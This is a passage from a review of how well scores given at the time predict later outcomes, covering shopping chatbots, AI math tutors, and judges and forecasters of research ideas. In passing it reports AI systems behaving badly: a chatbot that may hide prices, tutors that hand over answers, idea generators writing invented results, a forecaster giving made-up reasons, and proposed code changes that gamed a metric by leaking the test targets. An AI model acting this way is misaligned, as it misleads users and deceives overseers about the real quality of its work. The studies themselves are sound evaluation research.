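Ratings made in hindsight can also miss a bad recommendation if the customer doesn't learn the relevant facts. In another published example, the customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. A has them and costs $950, B has them and costs $770, and the entry for C, at $584, doesn't mention them. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommended A as the only suitable machine. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. The simulated outcome confirmed that A's racks were adjustable, but the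 customer never learned of B and so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this form of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. They also tried a version that reveals everything about all three products, but real customers rarely get that much information.

They offer a mathematical argument for looking further ahead. Suppose that each step's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous step's, with γ below 1, and that R is the difference between the best and worst possible benefit in a single step. An evaluator who sees N steps of the future can then misjudge the difference between two chatbots by at most

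γ^(N+1)R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 0.05 at N = 50. But the argument assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens in those steps. It also assumes that late consequences matter little, since at this γ a benefit that arrives after 50 steps counts for only about half a percent of its full size. That may be reasonable for buying a dishwasher, but it doesn't suit work whose main value comes late.

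The more serious limit is that the simulator must know the consequences. In the marketplace, the researchers had already written a table specifying whether B had 8K resolution when the conversation took place. The simulated outcome gave the evaluator this fact, which the customer lacked, rather than a prediction of an event nobody could yet know about. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier argument that criticism cannot provide information about later events. Much ordinary advice also involves an adviser who knows something the client will discover later. People can score a research idea before and after someone carries it out, but no such table exists for it, so a simulated result would be another guess.

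### Practice scores and exams

An exam can measure what students can do without the tutor, so the outcome of tutoring doesn't have to be simulated. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

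Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their books and notes. Another could use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt. The prompt contained the correct solution, common student mistakes, and an instruction to give hints and never the full answer.

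An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Students without AI averaged 0.28 in practice and 0.32 on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.14, or 48%, but lowered exam scores by 0.05, or 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 0.36, or 127%, and changed exam scores by −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

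Students using GPT Base scored well above students without AI in practice, but below them on the exam. Students using GPT Tutor did far better than those without AI in practice, but no better on the exam. Vague criteria or careless grading can't explain these gaps, because the maths problems had known answers and independent graders marked them. The practice scores accurately measured the work students handed in, but they were a bad measure of learning because they no longer showed how much of that work was the students' own.

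There is good evidence that students were copying. Their most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. When the researchers sent GPT-4 this request ten times for each problem, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, but its errors of reasoning had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they should have repeated some of the faulty reasoning on the exam. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, which would probably raise practice scores further without giving students any more reason to think for themselves.

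Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Those with GPT Base did not believe that they had learned less or done worse on the exam than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Like the shoppers, they gave favourable ratings before they knew the result. Nobody had trained this model on the students' ratings, so people can overestimate a tutor's help even without such training.

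Students took the exam right after practicing, in the same session. The results could show that they had not learned to solve the problems alone, but not whether any of the three groups would remember more a week or a term later.

### Tests a week later

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested students a week after they had practised. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent a class period on videos and practice problems in a program called NUMI. Half of the students also had an AI tutor, which offered hints and led them through their mistakes step by step. Separately, half had to answer three problems in a row correctly before they could move on. To separate learning from general ability, the later test had two questions on the topic a student had practised and two on a topic other students had practised.

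A streak of three correct answers is another immediate measure, and many learning programs treat it as a sign of mastery. Among students without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who achieved a streak in the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, the students under the rule did no better than those free to move on.

A streak of three correct answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student with a 50% chance of getting each problem right will get three in a row after an average of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 problems, and the rule keeps students working until they do. Oreopoulos and colleagues list lucky guesses, repeated exposure to similar problems and forgetting as possible explanations, but could not tell which mattered most.

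Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor raised the chance that the next attempt after a mistake was correct by 8.5 percentage points, but it added almost three minutes to the time they took to get back to a correct answer. On the later test, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. There was almost no difference on the matching question from the other topic, as one would expect if the tutor had taught them something.

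The evidence for this gain is suggestive at best (p = 0.065) and comes from a single question. Still, the gain is not trivial, since practising the first exercise raised scores by only about 4 points among students with neither the AI nor the rule. In FutureEd's *From the Field*, Oreopoulos describes the result as perhaps the first hint that such a tutor has some value compared with no AI.

Longer use has not produced a clear advantage so far. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning service Khan Academy. Students' gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether students use an available tutor than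 of how well it teaches those who do.

Other results are more favourable. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to get maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, although the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, describe a five-month high-school trial in which a program used signals from students' work to set the difficulty of the next problem. Its students did better on a final exam taken without AI than students who worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Feedback collected during practice can evidently help people learn, at least when a program uses it to decide what they practise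 next.

### Ratings of what tutors write

Most evaluations of AI tutors don't test what students learn. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models and recorded the strongest kind of evidence in each. In 76 of them, that evidence was at least a measure of teaching quality, such as whether a reply located the student's mistake. Ten measured what people learned, and only one tested delayed retention or transfer to new problems. Many of the others had different aims, such as building a better model of a student's knowledge, so these counts are not failure rates. But much of the field's apparent progress depends on ratings of the teaching itself.

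*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies that expert tutors, novices and seven language models gave to pupils' mistakes. Human annotators had given each reply up to 2 points each for identifying the mistake, showing where it was, giving some guidance and making clear what to do next. The larger models came close to the experts' average score, and the novices were well below it. Replies that pressed the pupil for accuracy or reasoning tended to score higher, and very polite ones lower.

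These qualities seem sensible in a tutor, and the instructions for GPT Tutor asked for nearly all of them. In one problem, students had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, the model was supposed to warn that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope. A reply that did this and asked the student to rearrange the equation would probably score close to 8 out of 8. Yet students who had this tutor did no better on the exam than those with only their books. This suggests that high-quality replies aren't enough to make a good tutor, though they may be necessary.

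Model judges add another source of error because, as Adak and colleagues note, they do not reproduce human ratings on some of the qualities that matter in teaching.

None of these studies shows that replies with higher ratings for teaching quality lead to more learning. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt. It uses records from a university course on AI in which students could use a chatbot for their assignments but not in their three exams. A language model labelled 14,637 of the chatbot's replies on a scale from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a complete solution). More than 95% were explanations or complete solutions.

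Lee and colleagues then tested whether the average level of help students received improved predictions of their exam scores. The students' earlier grades and the kinds of messages they sent already explained 12% to 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the level of help raised this by 1 to 2 percentage points. The increase was not significant for any exam, and the direction of the effect changed on the third.

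The kind of help may still make a difference. Each analysis had fewer than 180 students, nearly all of whom received the same kind of help, so a real effect would have been hard to detect. The labels recorded how much help a reply gave, not how good it was. Students who ask for complete solutions may also differ from their classmates in ways that grades do not capture.

Controlled trials are better suited to the question, and one offers some indirect support for the ratings. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment with Tutor CoPilot, a program that suggests replies to human tutors during a lesson. Tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were more likely to master the topics. This fits the view that guiding questions help, but the program may have improved the tutors' work in other ways. A difference between two groups of tutors also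 does not show that a judge could pick out the replies that taught the most.

Developers could try applying hindsight simulation to tutoring by having a tutor teach a simulated student and scoring the tutor on what the student can do afterwards. Adak and colleagues describe several such projects. In one, rewarding the tutor for getting problems solved quickly made it give away more solutions, as the GPT Base results would suggest. Others reward the tutor when a model of the student predicts that the student's next answer will be correct.

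But a simulated student is much harder to make accurate than a table of televisions. Adak and colleagues report that simulated students differ from real ones in the errors they make and in how they talk and learn. A simulated student may also learn from any reasonable hint, whereas a real one may ignore it and ask for the answer. A tutor could then do very well in training but have the same effect on real students' exam results as GPT Tutor.

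## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

A research idea may need months of work before anyone knows whether it was good, so few people have compared early opinions of ideas with later results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did so in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by paying researchers to carry out 43 ideas that experts had already scored.

### Forty-three ideas, about a hundred hours each

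The ideas came from an earlier study by the same Stanford group. Experts in natural-language processing wrote some of the proposals, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the others. All of them described new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as maths, coding or social bias, and had to be feasible within three months. Other experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, and gave the AI ideas higher average scores.

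For the new study, each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. Twenty-four people got an AI idea and 19 got a human one, without knowing which. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews.

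| Average score (1 to 10) | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, the effectiveness score measured how well reviewers expected the method to work, and afterwards how well it had done against existing methods. The AI ideas lost 1.88 points on this measure and the human ideas lost 0.05. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, even when each idea was counted only once.

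The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. Their average scores were higher after execution, but none of the differences is significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. The first calculation is safer because four reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about whether humans or AI produce better ideas. The AI ideas lost their early lead, but the study was too small to show that they fell behind. Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 meant an acceptable paper that a major AI conference would still reject.

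The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would succeed. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so those that first seemed more exciting tended to score somewhat lower afterwards. These correlations are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one from about −0.25 to 0.54.

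Human experts gave these early scores, so the study suggests that anyone may have trouble judging an idea from its proposal. It isn't evidence that model judges are worse than people. On average, the experts' effectiveness scores were roughly right for the human ideas but much too high for the AI ones. Perhaps the AI program had learned to write proposals that sounded promising, which made the usual signs of a good idea less reliable.

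### What reviewers had missed

Reviewers of the proposals often gave ideas credit for results they did not yet have. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias was "pretty hard to predict", but that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. After the ideas were carried out, nearly all reviewers discussed the actual results. One AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

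Nobody could have known that result from the proposal, but other problems were visible from the start. After the ideas were carried out, reviewers noticed that one method was very expensive to run, that another had been evaluated with different measures from earlier work, and that a third had been compared only with the simplest alternatives. One AI proposal called for a dataset that did not exist, so the researcher assigned to it had to drop that experiment. A more careful judge with a search engine might have caught some of these problems before anyone spent a hundred hours on the idea.

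The way people carried out the ideas might explain some of the drop. Six AI proposals had planned evaluations by human readers, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Reviewers had first liked one of the six largely for its plan to consult native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer complained that no people had checked its results. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the remaining AI ideas still lost 1.92 points for effectiveness. Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas than on human ones, 94 hours against 113. That difference probably doesn't explain much of the drop, since reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for code quality and for following the original plan.

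### Learning from thousands of earlier results

The execution study does not show how well a better judge could have predicted the results. Whether a prompting method raises a test score depends mostly on the method, the model and the test questions, all of which exist before anyone runs the experiment. Such results are therefore more predictable in principle than a college's decision on an essay, which depends on who else applies. Someone who had seen enough similar experiments might predict them well.

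Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods had won on more benchmarks. They collected pairs of methods that the same conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and removed the results from the descriptions. The model trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search papers published before June 2024. Every pair in the final test included at least one method published after that date.

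The trained system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no training scored 52%, and the other untrained models scored about the same. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which slightly understates the result. They asked every question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong unless the model chose the same method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. The untrained models may have had some relevant knowledge but been affected by the order of the options.

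The improvement came from training on which idea had won. When Wen and colleagues instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that led to the right answer, it scored 48%. Those explanations were apparently of little use as training material.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Combining the judgments of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave only 27 correct. A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system beats experts, but the experts' result fits the weak correlations in the execution study.

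In the most relevant test, Wen and colleagues used 33 comparisons that had not appeared online, each between an idea from that study and an existing method. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 (63.6%). This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. And if most of the new ideas lost, always choosing the existing method would also have been right more than half the time.

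A model could easily learn to game a forecaster like this. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest surface features that the system might rely on, such as technical complexity, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when the losing idea did, so the system relied on these features somewhat but not entirely. Wen and colleagues suggest using its predictions as a reward for training models to write ideas, but did not try it.

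### How far the forecasts carry over to new fields

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar accuracy with a much smaller model. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20% to 77%, again counting an answer as correct only if the model picked the same idea in both orders. GPT-5, without this training, scored 61%.

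This test was easier than predicting future research, because the test ideas came from the same period as the training ideas. Mule and colleagues also tested the model on 705 pairs from recent work in other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. Most versions of the trained model scored between 46% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5. But the best version reached 67% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without training on that collection. Some of what the model learned evidently applies elsewhere, but much of its advantage seems specific to the kind of research it trained on.

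Researchers also can't rely on such a model to explain why an idea will work. Mule and colleagues trained some versions to write out their reasoning and rewarded them mainly for choosing the right idea. In one of the most accurate versions, the reasoning gradually shrank to superficial remarks. For example, it gave "more recent" as a reason for choosing an idea when the descriptions contained no dates.

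A model can also use earlier results without further training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments on building and running AI models. Each record described a change, such as a different learning rate, and how much it had helped or hurt. Each experiment took about 65 hours on an H100, a powerful AI processor. Wang and colleagues put some of these records in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and asked it to predict the effects of unseen changes.

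They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual results put the changes in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Records of earlier experiments of the same kind raised the average correlation across five kinds of experiment from 0.51 to 0.77. For these predictions, the records mattered much more than the judge's ability. In one of the five kinds, going from low to maximum reasoning effort without records raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while low effort with records gave 0.89. The weakest of 13 models with records did better than the strongest without them.

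Records from one project were less useful in another, where they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also lead to wrong predictions. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for updating a model's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped in other projects, so a simple statistical method based on the most similar past cases predicted an improvement. But the project already used Muon, and the change made the results worse. Opus 5 had predicted this almost exactly without any records.

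These systems forecast within minutes, but they depend on feedback that took far longer to collect. Wen et al. and Mule et al. trained on past outcomes, and Wang et al. supplied them in the prompt. The forecasts therefore support using instant scores only where someone has already collected such outcomes.

### Small experiments before large ones

A small trial can supply some of the missing information before a full experiment. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Research Preference Models* on 1,000 pairs of machine-learning solutions written by an automated research program. Three leading models read the plans, the code and the scores of earlier solutions, and chose the better of each pair 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69% when another model weighed the reasoning of all three. GPT-5 reached 78.5% when it could instead run small experiments for five minutes,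 and 84% when it had four hours.

Foster and colleagues compared solutions by the best score that each one, or any later solution built on it, had reached, so a mediocre first version could win if it led to something good. This captures a little of a solution's value to later work. However, the research program had spent more effort on solutions with high early scores, giving them more chances to lead to successful later ones. This is a case of selective observation of outcomes, a problem discussed later among the tests of each method.

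If computers can run the experiments, one could train a model directly on the results instead of forecasting them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried this with Qwen3-30B, which proposed ways to improve the training of language models. Another program turned each proposal into code and ran it. Training Qwen3-30B this way raised the average result of its ideas but not the best result, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. Such ideas can earn a good average reward, but a research group may prefer many failures and one large success.

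Si and colleagues had more success when they showed models the results of earlier ideas and asked for improvements, without changing the models' weights. Within ten rounds, this search found a training method that enabled a small model to solve 69.4% of a set of maths problems. The standard method reached 48.0%, and the best student's method in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%.

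Even measured results need protection from reward hacking. During development of the experiments, some proposed changes let a model see the words it was supposed to predict, which made its score meaningless. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

### Choosing experiments better than experts do

By October 2026, the best models were better than strong human researchers at at least one kind of research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test proposed each experiment, a separate coding model ran it, and the model under test used the report to decide what to try next. The model under test could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

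In a sample task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Much of the pool is spam, menus and other clutter. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts good text in each language. The researcher might start with equal shares for all nine languages, then try a filter or a different mix.

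Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each of eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated

compute multiplier = (computing the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing the model needed to reach it)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much compute as the expert baseline. The size of this lead is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human.

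This is strong evidence against the view that models have no research judgement. But the models did not have to predict which idea would work, because they could try something, see the score and change course. The experts who first scored the 43 ideas had only the written proposals.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 final submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the better submissions combined or adapted known methods. The same was true of the human submissions, so the lack of new components may reflect the tasks and the time limit as much as any weakness of the models.

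### Research that takes years or never yields a number

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, reliable scores. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the models could check their progress throughout. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the practice scores on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had not faced the harder version. Still, it suggests that the models' success depends partly on having a clear score to pursue.

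Slow results create a more basic problem for forecasters because the examples they learn from will be out of date. If the worth of an idea becomes clear only after ten years, the newest examples with known outcomes are ideas from ten years ago, and AI research from 2016 would be a doubtful guide to which proposals deserve support now. A quicker measure, such as citations, would shorten the wait, but forecasters would need to check it against the outcome people care about.

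For research without numerical results, such as philosophy, a forecaster could still learn to predict what experts will think of the work in five years, when their opinion may well be better informed than it was at first. But the forecaster would still be predicting opinion, and the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed about which proposal was better.

A good forecaster of benchmark scores might correctly predict that the first group's classifier for catching dishonest answers would fail on new questions, and rank the proposal near the bottom. That ranking would not account for the software that the second group later needed. Foster and colleagues' measure gives credit for later work, but only for solutions to the same task that one program built within a day.

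Forecasts can still help with long projects, since most include many short experiments with measurable results. A group studying dishonesty in models over five years could use a forecaster to choose which classifier to test this week. The group would still have to decide for itself whether classifiers are worth studying. Jaffe and Sherburn count the choice of problems as part of research taste, but their tasks do not measure it.

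## Model judges compared with later citations

A benchmark score shows whether a method works, but citations are better evidence of whether other researchers used it, since researchers mostly cite work they built on, disputed or compared with their own. Citations are also the easiest later result to compare with a model's judgement of research, because databases record them for millions of papers.

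### Two hundred ideas and the papers that followed

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used citations to score ideas that nobody had set out to test. A model wrote ideas based on literature from before June 2023, and a program searched for similar papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it resembled a well-cited paper, on the theory that it had anticipated the field's direction.

Jiang compared two systems built on Llama-3.3-70B. The retrieval-based system read an existing paper, looked for open problems in it, searched for related work and proposed a method. The plain system received only a topic name and a request for an idea. Each wrote 100 ideas on ten topics in AI.

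To match ideas with papers, the program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. It searched 27,589 later papers and kept up to 20 for each idea, all with a similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper p had an impact of

h(p) = 0.6ĉ(p) + 0.4v(p)

Here ĉ(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most cited gets 1, and v(p) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score was the highest h(p) among its matches, or 0 if it had none. A second model, Qwen3-32B, judged the same ideas on a scale from 1 to 10.

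| | Retrieval-based ideas | Plain ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Later-impact score (0 to 1) | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Share with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's rating for novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's rating for expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's rating for feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The two systems' later-impact scores differed by a factor of 2.5, but the judge gave them almost the same overall ratings. It rated expected impact higher for the system with the lower later-impact score. Among the retrieval-based ideas, judged novelty had a correlation of −0.29 with the later-impact score, so ideas rated more novel tended to score lower. Feasibility was the only rating that correlated positively with the score, at 0.25. None of the correlations among the plain ideas was significant.

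Jiang calls an idea overhyped if the judge rated it highly but the later literature did not bear it out. One such idea proposed a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems with several AI agents. It scored 8.0 but matched no later paper, and Jiang considers it too broad to have become a paper. Jiang calls the opposite kind of idea a hidden gem. One example proposed improving image generators by running them in stages and training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It scored only 7.33 but resembled a later paper with 53 citations.

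That second label depends on a small difference in ratings. Jiang counts the judge as correct on another idea, which it rated 7.67. Each rating is the average of three whole-number scores, so the two ideas differ by one point on one of those scores.

### What the matching score rewards

The main problem with this design is that an idea can score only by resembling something that people later published. Original ideas have fewer close matches, so the scoring method itself contributes to a negative correlation with novelty. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real trends.

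The judge's training data could produce the same correlation. Qwen3-32B came out in 2025 and may well have been trained on some of the later papers. A lower novelty score for an idea that appeared in one of them would be justified, so even a perfect judge of novelty could have done badly on this test.

Despite its name, the later-impact score also depends little on citations. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403. Most papers have very few citations compared with the most cited one, so nearly all of that score must come from the 0.4 given for appearing at a leading conference. About 8% of the papers in the pool appeared at one. If each matched paper independently had an 8% chance of being a conference paper, an idea with nine matches (the retrieval-based system's average) would have a 53% chance of matching at least one (1 − 0.92⁹). With three matches, close to the plain system's average,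 the chance would be 22%. This rough calculation suggests that the retrieval-based system may have won largely by writing about crowded areas of research.

The ratio of 2.5 also depends on the similarity threshold. Nearly all the similarities fell between 0.91 and 0.98. The retrieval-based ideas scored higher than the plain ones throughout, but the ratio was 1.1 with a threshold of 0.93 and 3.8 with a threshold of 0.965.

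Llama-3.3-70B's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have read some of the papers it was meant to anticipate. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but it increases the risk of leakage. One of the model's most successful ideas matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper from August 2023 with 1,397 citations. Both systems used the same model, so the leak doesn't obviously favour either, though reading a related paper might have helped the retrieval-based system recall what came next.

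The study is weak evidence that judges undervalue good ideas, because it used a single judge model and its outcome measure has so many problems. It does show that an overall rating can miss a large difference between two sets of ideas. The judge couldn't distinguish proposals grounded in particular papers from proposals that a model wrote from only a topic.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report much better results for a judge that learned from citations. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their definition, a paper's impact is the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

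I(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + E[c_3(p)] + …

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year t. Nobody can observe an endless sum, so in practice they used the citations that each paper had received so far.

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million on the preprint server arXiv. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and the more cited one led by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. The model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned at length, and received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

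On 1,000 new pairs, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%. As in the forecasting studies, an answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training.

One pair from 2025 compared a new reinforcement learning algorithm with a method for generating practice instructions that appeared a week later. The trained model correctly chose the algorithm. It reasoned in part that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than recipes for making data, which change quickly. This argument is sensible and doesn't depend on knowing the authors. Training also helped when both papers in a pair had the same computer scientist as an author, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise work from famous groups.

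One reason these judges do so much better than Jiang's is that they read about finished work. An abstract usually reports how well a method performed, whereas the ideas in Jiang's study had no results yet. In the execution study, expert opinions of the AI-written ideas fell sharply once such results came in.

The pairs that Tong and colleagues used were also fairly easy. In the main test, the more-cited paper led by at least 32 citations and had at least twice as many as the other. Jiang's judge had to distinguish between ideas written by the same model to a similar standard. It also rated each idea alone, on a scale with no fixed meaning, while Tong and colleagues asked directly which of two papers had more citations.

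GPT-5.4 may also have benefited from remembering which of the older papers became famous. Memory can't explain much of the trained model's success, because its accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after its base model was released. Tong and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.4.

So models may well be able to tell which finished papers will be popular but still struggle to tell which proposals are worth pursuing. It is less clear that the trained judge learned anything deeper than popularity. The same training improved its predictions of peer-review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%, and of online attention, from 78.1% to 86.3%. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of general scientific taste, but the model may instead have learned what people like at first sight, since reviewers and social media users both react soon after a paper appears.

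### Ideas that the citation judge rewarded

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. The model read a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, and the reward for each idea was its share of wins against the others. After training, its ideas beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time.

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided each contest by majority vote. Nobody carried out these ideas or asked human experts about them. Tong and colleagues checked the panel on pairs of published papers, where it picked the more cited paper 84.4% of the time. This gives the panel some support, but as before, the evidence is limited because ideas, unlike published papers, have no results to read about.

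The ideas may have been presented with invented results. The prompt asked for an abstract like those in typical academic papers. In one example, even the untrained model wrote that experiments showed its method "significantly mitigates" a known problem, though nobody had run any. A panel that reads such abstracts may reward whichever invented result sounds better.

Learning from citations also accounts for only part of the improvement. A model trained with rewards from an untrained judge won 73.0% of its contests, so the citation data added 8.5 points. Tong and colleagues list the lack of experiments as a limitation and suggest carrying out some of the ideas.

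### Peer reviewers and model reviewers

Whether a model judge is good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) compared human and model reviews of submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They counted the citations that 126 of the submissions received over 17 months.

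The model, GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts. In direct rating it scored each paper alone, and in group rating it scored five random papers together. A third method, Elo, comes from chess and uses comparisons between two papers. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. A gains 16 points for beating an equally rated paper and 29 for beating one rated 400 points higher.

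| | Correlation with citations | Correlation after allowing for human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.568 | n/a |
| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.140 |
| Direct rating | 0.238 | 0.090 |

Human scores correlated most strongly with citations. The reviewers may have caused some of that correlation themselves, because their scores help decide which papers are accepted, and acceptance brings readers. But the correlation was still 0.430 among accepted papers alone, so acceptance can't be the whole explanation.

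The second column shows what each method adds to the human scores. For Elo and direct rating, the remaining correlation was not statistically significant. Group rating kept most of its correlation, and its agreement with the human reviewers was only 0.242, so it seems to have captured something they missed. In this sample, combining group rating with the human scores would raise the correlation with citations from 0.57 to about 0.62, a modest but useful gain for a method so cheap to run. Huang and Zhou present the combination as an idea to test further, which seems right given that they tested one small model on 126 papers from one conference.

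An earlier study, *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025), found that citations over five years correlated more strongly with scores from the open model gpt-oss-120b (0.21) than with human review scores (0.14). The two studies are hard to compare because in this one the model read full papers and the sample was chosen partly by how successful the papers became. Both correlations are low, and the higher one accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

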